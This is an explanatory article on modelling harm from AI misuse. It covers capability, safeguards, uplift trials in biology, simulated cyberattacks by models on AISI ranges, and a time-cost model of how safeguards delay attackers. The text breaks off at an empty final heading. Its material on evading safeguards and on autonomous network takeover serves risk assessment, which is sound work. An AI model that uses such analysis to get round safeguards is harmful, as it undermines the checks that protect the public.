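# Capability, safeguards and harm from AI misuse as a causal model

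## The causal model and the ideas behind it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence model to cause harm, for example to write malicious software, commit fraud or plan an attack. The amount of harm depends on the model's capability and safeguards, as well as on who attempts the misuse and what other tools they have. Capability is what a model can do without safeguards. A safeguard, also called a mitigation or safety measure, is anything meant to reduce harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, monitoring use or banning accounts.

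In a simple causal model, capability raises the harm that misuse could do, and safeguards determine how much of that potential harm actually occurs. If this is right, we have to consider a capable AI model and its safeguards together to judge how dangerous the model is or how much a safeguard helps.

### Causes, counterfactuals and confounders

In *Causal Inference*, a textbook for health and social scientists, Hernán and Robins (2020) ask whether one pedestrian looking up at the sky makes others look up too. This simple example can illustrate most of the causal vocabulary.

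A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow. Here an arrow runs from "the first pedestrian looks up" to "the second pedestrian looks up". Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim because it means that one variable has no direct effect on the other for anyone. An intervention sets a variable's value rather than observing it, as when a researcher pays an actor to stop on the pavement and look up. A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had gone differently. The second pedestrian looked up, and if she would not have done so had the first kept walking, then the first pedestrian's glance had a causal effect on her.

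A confounder is a common cause of two things that can make one look like the cause of the other. If a loud noise overhead makes two pedestrians look up, an observer who ignores the noise will overestimate the first pedestrian's influence on the second. A researcher can solve this problem by paying an actor to take the first pedestrian's place and look up at moments chosen by coin toss, because the noise then doesn't affect when the actor looks.

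An effect modifier changes how strongly one thing affects another. If tourists follow a stranger's gaze more readily than locals do, being a tourist modifies the effect of the gaze. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives a real example involving smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. Among people not exposed to asbestos, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers, a difference of 0.84 percentage points. Among people exposed to it, the risk was 0.67% for non-smokers and 4.5% for smokers, a difference of 3.83 points. Smoking alone raises the risk by 0.84 points and asbestos alone by 0.56, a total of 1.40, but the two together raise it by 4.39.

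Whether a factor counts as an effect modifier can depend on the scale. In the same data, smoking multiplies the risk by about 8.6 without asbestos and by about 6.7 with it. Asbestos therefore seems to weaken the effect of smoking when the effect is measured as a ratio, but greatly strengthens it when the effect is measured as a difference. The tutorial treats differences as more relevant to public health because they show how many people an intervention would spare. Differences are also the more relevant measure for misuse, where the concern is the number of victims or the money lost.

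### The graph of misuse

Harm is the end point of the graph. Arrows lead to it from the model's capability, its safeguards, the people who attempt misuse (their number, skill and persistence) and the other tools they could use, such as search engines, textbooks and rival models.

The arrow from capability should correspond to an intervention that someone could describe. Hernán and Robins make this point with weight loss, which has no single effect on mortality because dieting and exercise can change the risk of death in different ways. "More capability" is just as vague until someone specifies how the model becomes more capable. The clearest interpretation is that a capable model replaces a weak one and everything else stays the same.

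*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities from its available affordances. Absolute capabilities are the full set of behaviours the system can exhibit. Available affordances are the resources and opportunities open to it, such as internet access, and they determine which capabilities it can exercise at a given moment. The distinction helps to separate capability from safeguards, because guardrails, staged release and prompt filters restrict affordances but can leave absolute capabilities unchanged.

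This is also why safeguards modify the link from capability to harm instead of acting as a separate cause. A filter can only block help that the model was able to give. If a model cannot write working malware, training it to refuse requests for malware prevents no harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on the same dependence. It treats evidence that a model lacks the requisite capability as a core argument that the model needs no heightened mitigations. Where the capability does exist, the mitigations aim to make it difficult or unappealing for the wrong people to access.

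The standard causal graph cannot show that safeguards change the effect of capability on harm. Arrows from both variables to harm mean only that both affect it. Hernán and Robins give the example of heart transplants and the quality of hospital care. The graph is the same whether a transplant has effects in the same direction in good and ordinary hospitals, opposite effects in the two, or an effect in only one of them. Some researchers have drawn an arrow that points at another arrow, which is how most people would sketch the role of safeguards. Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2020), in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions*, find this intuitive but inconsistent with the theory behind the graphs. They propose a companion graph in which the end point is the size of an effect instead of the outcome. For misuse, that end point would be "the effect of capability on harm", with an arrow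 into it from safeguards. The availability of other tools would also have an arrow into it, because a capable model adds little for someone who already has an equally good one.

*Heat, humidity and health impacts* uses "effect modification" only for studies of a single cause whose effect varies in strength, and "interaction" where the effects of both causes are of interest, as they are here. Hernán and Robins count a variable as an effect modifier only if the cause does not affect it. Developers often add safeguards because a model has become more capable, so real deployments can violate that condition.

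### Baseline, harm potential and residual risk

The baseline is the harm expected if the model were not available. This is rarely zero, because fraud and hacking existed before language models. Harm potential is the harm expected if the model were available with no safeguards. Residual risk is the harm expected with safeguards in place, and realised harm is the harm that actually happens with them in place. Averted harm is harm potential minus residual risk. Harm potential, residual risk and realised harm all include damage that would have occurred without the model, so the baseline must be subtracted to find the model's own contribution.

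These terms refine an older pair from safety engineering, hazard and risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a hazard as a source of danger and risk as including the likelihood that the source will deliver actual damage. Their example is the ocean. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and someone who crosses it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one, though the ocean is the same. They write the relation symbolically as

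risk = hazard / safeguards

and conclude that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. In the case of misuse, dangerous capability is the ocean and the safeguards are the ship. The fraction should not be taken literally, however. A fixed divisor would cut the harm from every model by the same proportion, whereas a refusal filter on a model that cannot help anyone cuts nothing.

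Machinery safety includes a step between hazard and harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes this chain from the international standard ISO 12100, in which a hazard leads to a hazardous situation and then to harm. A hazardous situation arises once a person is exposed to the hazard, so a hot surface in a locked room injures nobody. The nearest equivalent in misuse is a malicious user obtaining working help from the model, which refusals, filters and access limits all aim to prevent.

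Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the engineering terms to the most advanced AI models. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they can't, they reduce its risk. Someone must then decide whether to tolerate the risk that remains, which is called residual risk. A nuclear plant, for example, always carries some risk of a radiological spill. In their AI example, a model learns information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data, and developers can't completely design this out because the dataset is so large. The developer then adds refusal training and further guardrails, and must either accept the remaining risk or keep working to reduce it.

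Work on AI uses the word "hazard" in different ways. Feakins and colleagues observe that research on safety arguments for advanced models concentrates on hazardous capabilities. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead gives biased text produced by a language model as its example of a hazard, which is one step later in the causal chain. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". These roughly correspond to realised harm and harm potential, except that harm potential is a quantity, so it needs a probability as well as a source of danger.

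Probability and severity can also be combined in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the two without specifying a formula. *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, gives the common engineering version, which multiplies the probability of an event per year by its consequences in money to get an expected loss per year. Kaplan and Garrick regard this product as misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer to keep the full list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. Expected loss is good enough for an example with one kind of event of one size, but their objection applies fully to catastrophic misuse.

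### A worked example

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of misuse, and each success does $1 million of damage. With a weak model, 1% of attempts succeed with or without safeguards. With a capable model, 4% succeed without safeguards and 1.5% with them. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Assessors of real systems can rarely be so exact, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, where historical data are scarce.

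| Expected harm per year | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | $10 million (1% succeed) | $10 million (1% succeed) |
| Capable model | $40 million (4% succeed) | $15 million (1.5% succeed) |

The effect of capability is the difference between the rows, which is $30 million a year without safeguards and $5 million with them. The effect of safeguards is the difference between the columns, which shows that safeguards avert no harm from the weak model and $25 million of harm a year from the capable one.

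Adding the separate effects gives the wrong answer. Starting from the weak model without safeguards, the switch to the capable model adds $30 million, and safeguards on the weak model change nothing, so simple addition predicts a rise of $30 million when both changes happen together. The actual rise is $5 million. The tutorial's formula for interaction measures the gap:

15 − 40 − 10 + 10 = −25

Here the choice of scale does not rescue the simple view, since capability multiplies harm by 4 without safeguards and by 1.5 with them.

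Calculating the baseline requires assuming that the weak model offers nothing a search engine does not. Then 1% of attempts would succeed with no model, and the baseline is $10 million. The capable model has a harm potential of $40 million. It contributes $30 million of that, and safeguards remove five-sixths of its contribution. Perfect safeguards on this model would still leave $10 million of harm a year, because people could still use a search engine.

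Residual risk is $15 million, but realised harm in any one year may be higher or lower. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the expected 15 successes have a standard deviation of nearly 4, so a year with 11 or 19 would be unremarkable. For a rarer and larger harm, it would be much harder to infer the risk from what happened in a given year. A 4% yearly chance of a single $1 billion disaster has the same expected loss as the capable model without safeguards, $40 million, but in most years no disaster would happen.

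The example also holds the number of attempts fixed, so capability and safeguards affect only the success rate. But real safeguards may discourage people from trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), for instance, estimates the effort needed to evade safeguards and uses that estimate to model how much the obstacle deters misuse.

Researchers can observe only one cell of the table for a given model at a given time. A company that releases the capable model with safeguards can at best count about $15 million of harm. It can't observe the $40 million that would have followed without safeguards, so it can't observe the $25 million averted either. Hernán and Robins explain that only one of an individual's counterfactual outcomes ever occurs, so researchers usually estimate average effects across many individuals, ideally by assigning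 the treatment at random. But no company can responsibly give a model without safeguards to randomly chosen would-be attackers. Researchers have to estimate the missing cells in other ways, such as uplift experiments, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model, and tests in which people deliberately attack the safeguards.

Comparisons over time are a poor substitute. Suppose the company first offers the weak model without safeguards, then a year later switches to the capable model and adds safeguards, and harm rises from $10 million to $15 million. This doesn't show that capability adds only $5 million or that safeguards made matters worse, because the two cells differ in both capability and safeguards.

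Attribution also depends on the missing cells. If the company had released the capable model without safeguards, the harm would have been $40 million. Releasing the weak model instead would have prevented $30 million of that harm, and adding safeguards to the capable model would have prevented $25 million. These amounts sum to $55 million, more than the total harm, so dividing the $40 million between capability and missing safeguards requires a rule that the table does not contain.

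## How capability creates harm potential, and how that is measured

In the worked example, the capable model raises the success rate from 1% to 4% by assumption. A real model's skill adds harm potential only where it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped a particular kind of actor. Clear explanations of basic laboratory technique could help a novice a lot, but a trained virologist already knows the technique. If neither can buy a material they need, the explanations don't help either of them succeed.

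The totals in the example could come from the following mix of people.

| | Attempts per year | Successes with the weak model | Successes with the capable model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 750 | 0 | 30 (4%) |
| Experts | 250 | 10 (4%) | 10 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) |

Here the capable model makes novices as successful as experts and doesn't help the experts. It adds $30 million of expected harm a year, all from novices' attempts. If experts had made every attempt, 40 would have succeeded without the model, so it would have added no expected harm.

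If the number of attempts and the damage per success stay fixed, the harm that an unsafeguarded model adds to the baseline is a sum over the kinds of actor:

added harm = Σ attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

Novices contribute 750 × (0.04 − 0) × $1 million, or $30 million, and experts contribute zero. The difference in brackets is the uplift, and most experiments on misuse are designed to estimate it for one kind of actor and one kind of task.

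### Why a benchmark score is not enough

The easiest way to measure capability is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers can score. Language models do very well on some benchmarks about risky areas of biology. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, according to a result cited in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

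A benchmark has no control group, so its score doesn't show how often a person could have found the same answer with a search engine, or whether lacking the answer was what held them back. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) also notes that experts write the questions in technical language. Expert users can ask precise questions and notice when a model is wrong, but novices may be unable to do either. Benchmarks also don't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

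A model's score when working alone can be a poor guide to what a person achieves with it. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone scored 0.492 on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 0.253. The novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, novices with models did better than the best model alone (0.278 versus 0.211), though a few participants had found some of its questions online.

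### How an uplift experiment works

In an uplift experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The treatment group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as the share of people who finish. Random assignment prevents confounding by skill or determination, like the coin toss in the pedestrian example.

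The gap between the groups estimates the average effect of having access to the model, rather than using it, for people like these volunteers on this task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some members of the treatment group hardly used the models, but their results still count towards the average.

A model's measured effect also depends on what the control group may use. If the control group has only the internet, the study compares the model with search engines, videos and textbooks. That was close to the true baseline when few capable models existed, but people without access to one model today can still use its rivals. To estimate a new model's marginal risk, researchers would have to give the control group the models already on the market. Otherwise, if those models help at all, the study will overstate what the new one adds.

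### Three trials with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates from around Boston. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

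The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy research. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

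The interval is wide because very few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the control group would succeed, and outside forecasters had also expected more people to succeed than did. The researchers calculate that, at the actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

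In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This comparison is less reliable, however, because it excludes people who dropped out, and having a model may have affected who did.

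Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the treatment group than in the control group. After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. So for novices using mid-2025 models, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

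*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test then detected the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other.

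With ten people, these numbers can't establish an effect. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to it about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and conclude from it that an uplift experiment needs a task that few people in the control group can complete, because otherwise the model has little room to improve on their results. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, a task so hard that almost nobody completed it with or without a model.

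Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They randomly assigned 47 of the novices, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to work with or without models. The other ten, who had studied subjects such as English or philosophy, answered written questions over two months and alternated between working with and without models.

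Access to models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5/95, or about 0.053, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%.

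Novices with AI models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, while experts scored 0.222. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The one exception to the general pattern was a long virology task on which models gave no advantage. Participants scored 0.582 without models and 0.534 with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper describing the method behind the task, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for the right literature, where models would have helped. The evidence is weak because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, it fits the idea that the same capability can add a lot or nothing, depending on what the person already has.

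### Why the laboratory results were weaker

The computer-based tasks end when someone submits an answer, but laboratory work also requires the person to carry out the procedure. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for someone untrained in biology. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description.

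The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but ordered the right ones about as often. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. In the larger trial, people with models became less convinced over time that AI was helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

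The more steps a task has, the less likely someone is to complete them all. Someone with an even chance of completing each of three steps will complete all three only one time in eight. Most participants in the large trial failed at some step, so the main outcome rarely reflected progress on the early steps.

Chance could also explain some of the gap between the studies. The computer-based study's interval, converted to a ratio of success rates, starts at about 2.4, slightly below the top of the laboratory trial's interval, so the two overlap. But the studies measured different things, and there is no reason to expect one true figure for uplift in biology.

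### From volunteers to attackers

Volunteers are an imperfect substitute for people who want to cause harm, and the differences could make the estimate too high or too low. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour and barred them from studying the subject outside the sessions or seeking help from other people. A determined attacker could spend years on a project, recruit a skilled partner or learn to use AI much better than the participants did after four hours of training. But many would-be attackers may be less capable than Boston undergraduates, and none could count on having a fully equipped laboratory.

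None of the three studies gave models to experts, so they can't show how uplift differs between novices and experts. Hong and colleagues looked for factors that changed the uplift in the cell culture task, including earlier experience with biology and with AI, and found none. But their participants all had little experience, and the trial was so small that it could detect only large differences.

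Models also become outdated before researchers can publish trials of them. The Los Alamos participants used ChatGPT o1. The larger trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. By December 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider it impractical to run a laboratory trial for every new model. They recommend a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, followed by cheap benchmarks that test new models at those points.

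Leaving safeguards on changes what a study measures. In the worked example, a perfect experiment would measure an uplift of three percentage points with safeguards off and half a point with them on. Using the second result as a measure of harm potential would underestimate the model's contribution by a factor of six.

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. This brings their result closer to harm potential, although removing classifiers does not undo a model's training to refuse. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, but 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, so the safeguards probably lowered the estimate only a little. However, the participants were answering test questions, and the safeguards might have blocked openly malicious requests more often.

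### Simulated cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, researchers can test a model without human participants because the model can carry out the whole task itself. They use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without affecting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range named The Last Ones, in which taking full control of a small corporate network takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them all.

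In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 runs. Later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published updated results for both models in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By December AISI had also tested three newer OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a harder range.

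| AISI results published | Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Later update | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Later update | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
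| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.5's 3 successes in 10 runs and Mythos Preview's 6 in 10, because both figures come from the same update. But with so few runs, these results are compatible with true success rates of about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview. The results also depend on how much computation AISI allows. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better on The Last Ones with a larger budget, so the scores may understate what the model can do.

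The Last Ones is easier than a real target. AISI says its ranges at the time had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The attack also began with access to the network. Success therefore showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy removes some of these limits because it has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured capability alone.

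Even this network differed from a real company's. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that it had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations use to manage logins. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier.

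Like a benchmark, a cyber range has no control group. A skilled attacker may already be able to take over a weakly defended network, in which case the model saves some hours of work. It could also let a novice carry out an attack they couldn't manage before. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

For experienced attackers, the main obstacle may be labour. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AI attack tools give typical attackers no new capability but make attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous. An experiment that compared success rates per attempt would not detect this effect. In the worked example, suppose AI left the success rate at 1% but let people make 4,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000. Forty attempts would succeed and cause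 $40 million in harm, the same as when the success rate rises to 4%.

### Materials, skill and intent as bottlenecks

Uplift evidence may overstate the danger because an attacker needs more than information. The novices in the computer-based study answered questions far better with AI, but they did not have to make anything. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a stocked laboratory, which spared them the work of obtaining materials and setting up equipment, and most still failed. The volunteers in both studies also had no wish to cause harm. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe an AI capability as neutral in itself and risky only because of its user's intentions and actions.

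These bottlenecks make harm less likely, but they do not necessarily cancel the uplift. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of obtaining the materials for an attack and, if they get them, a 10% chance of doing the technical work. Their overall chance of success is 1%. A model that doubles the second chance to 20% raises the overall chance to 2%. The attack will still almost certainly fail, but the expected harm has doubled. The extra percentage point matters a great deal if a successful attack could kill thousands of people, though it may not matter much if the damage would be limited. The uplift disappears only if some other obstacle stops everyone, or if the model helps with a step that people could already manage.

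Intent affects harm through the number of attempts. If no novice wanted to cause harm, a model that helped only novices would add none. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that AI could expand the pool of people with enough specialist knowledge to attempt an attack. Even if only a tiny fraction of that pool intends harm, a larger pool will contain more such people.

Skill may not remain a bottleneck either. Growing cells is hands-on work, and the large trial gave some evidence that models helped with it. The objection is still persuasive for novices in biology, where the best laboratory evidence suggests a modest effect and the trial spared participants some of the hardest obstacles. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, which need little beyond a computer and network access. On Zero Energy, the models supplied the technical skill. A real attacker would still need intent, a way to use such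 a model without its safeguards, and a target whose defenders failed to respond.

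## How safeguards lower harm, and how their effect is tested

Someone who wants a capable model's help with an attack has to get past its safeguards, which can obstruct the attack in several ways. To compare them, it helps to write expected harm as a product:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In the running example, the harm with the capable model and safeguards is 1,000 × 1.5% × $1 million, or $15 million a year. Halving any of the three factors would halve the harm. Safeguards differ in which factor they lower and in whether they also reduce the harm people can do without the model.

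### What each kind of safeguard changes

Access limits reduce attempts to cause harm with the model. A developer can check users' identities, reserve the riskiest functions for vetted organisations and ban accounts that keep making suspicious requests.

People shut out of the model may still attempt attacks without it. Suppose access limits kept 600 of the 1,000 would-be attackers away from the capable model, which had no other safeguards. The remaining 400 would succeed 4% of the time, or 16 times. If the 600 fell back on search engines and succeeded 1% of the time, they would add six more successes. Harm would then fall from $40 million to $22 million, rather than to the $16 million expected if the 600 gave up. If they moved to an equally capable rival model instead, harm would not fall at all.

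Refusal training and filters lower the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour, whereas a filter checks requests, answers or both. Developers have to maintain these safeguards because people keep looking for weaknesses in them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours and pays people who report weaknesses.

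Removing dangerous material from the training data also lowers the chance of success, but in a different way. Clymer and colleagues distinguish gating a capability, which keeps the wrong people from reaching it, from shaping a model so that it lacks the capability. In the causal graph, gating weakens the effect of capability on harm, while shaping lowers capability itself. If shaping worked perfectly, the capable model would be no more dangerous than the weak one, so a filter would have no added harm to prevent.

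Shaping rarely works perfectly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing dangerous data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers can't easily find every dangerous document in a huge dataset. Some dangerous skills are also valuable, since a model that codes well can help both software companies and hackers.

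Society's own defences lower the damage from each successful attack, or the chance that an attack succeeds, whatever tool the attacker uses. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. These defences also lower the baseline, which refusals and filters do not affect. If faster detection halved the damage from each successful attack, expected harm in the running example would fall from $15 million to $7.5 million with the safeguarded model, and from $10 million to $5 million with no model.

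### Which safeguards survive publication of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and modify the model on their own computers, and the developer can't undo the release.

| Safeguard | Factor it lowers | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, access limits, bans | Attempts made with the model | Lost |
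| Filters on requests and answers | Chance of success | Lost, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Refusal training | Chance of success | Present at first, but users can remove it |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Chance of success, by lowering capability | Largely survives |
| Society's defences | Damage per success, or chance of success with any tool | Survive |

Developers can also try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. This costs much less than training a new model on filtered data, but Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can reverse it. They describe data filtering as more robust, and safeguards for open-weight models overall as immature.

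In the running example, publishing the capable model's weights would therefore raise expected harm from $15 million back towards $40 million. Some risk models represent how a model is released as a multiplier on exposure.

### The time-cost model

A filter often slows attackers down, and some of them give up, but it rarely makes an attack impossible. Clymer and colleagues turn this idea into a quantitative model of how much harm an AI system adds. They apply it to novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

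The calculation starts with experts estimating, for each length of time t, the probability that someone who spends that long on an attempt will succeed. They do this for a world without the AI model, p_none(t), and for a world with an unguarded version of it, p_pre(t). Both probabilities normally rise with time, and p_pre rises sooner because the model speeds up the work.

Next, the experts estimate how long people are willing to spend. T is the time that a randomly chosen attacker will invest before giving up, and f_T(t) is its probability density, which describes how common each level of patience is. With a for the expected number of attempts and D for the expected damage per success, the risk without the AI model is

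R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. (The paper prints p_pre in this formula, but its definitions require p_none.) The risk with the safeguarded model has the same form:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The developer finds p_post, the probability of success with safeguards in place, by adding the time that safeguards cost:

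p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

r is the number of dangerous requests the attacker has got the model to answer, and Q is the number per week that they would make to a model without safeguards. Without safeguards, reaching r requests would therefore take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the extra time spent getting past safeguards for those r requests. The equation means that an attacker with r answers is equally likely to succeed with or without safeguards, but takes E(r) weeks longer to get those answers when there are safeguards. E(r) varies from person to person, so a full calculation averages over it.

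The harm that the safeguarded model adds is then

U = R(post) − R(none)

The developer compares U with the most risk it is prepared to accept, and releases the model only if U is lower.

### The running example in weeks

Suppose success takes 40 weeks without AI, 10 weeks with the unguarded capable model and 35 weeks with the safeguarded one. An attacker succeeds if, and only if, they spend the required time. The integral then reduces to the share of people willing to spend at least that long. The earlier split between novices and experts does not apply here, because attackers differ only in how long they are willing to spend.

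| | Weeks needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 40 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | $10 million |
| Capable model, no safeguards | 10 | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | $40 million |
| Capable model, with safeguards | 35 | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | $15 million |

If an attack needs 50 answers and the attacker makes five requests a week, the requests take r/Q = 50/5 = 10 weeks. Safeguards add E(50) = 25 weeks, or about half a week per request. U is $15 million − $10 million = $5 million a year.

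Another five weeks of delay would remove the remaining $5 million. Further delay would not reduce the risk, because an attacker can finish in 40 weeks without the model. The equation for p_post does not include this limit. If safeguards stretched an attack to 60 weeks and only 0.5% of attackers would persist that long, the formula would put the risk at $5 million, half the baseline, as though releasing the model had prevented attacks. To avoid this, p_post(t) should never fall below p_none(t). The one exception is an attacker who spends weeks trying to get past the safeguards before giving up on the model, and so finishes later than if they had never tried it.

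The value of a delay also depends on the attackers' patience. The 25-week delay averts $25 million in harm because 25 of the 40 people who would spend ten weeks on an attack would not spend 35. If all 40 were willing to continue for 35 weeks, the same safeguards would avert nothing. Patience is probably the hardest input to estimate, because doing so requires knowing how long people who have never attempted an attack would keep going.

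### Measuring the delay

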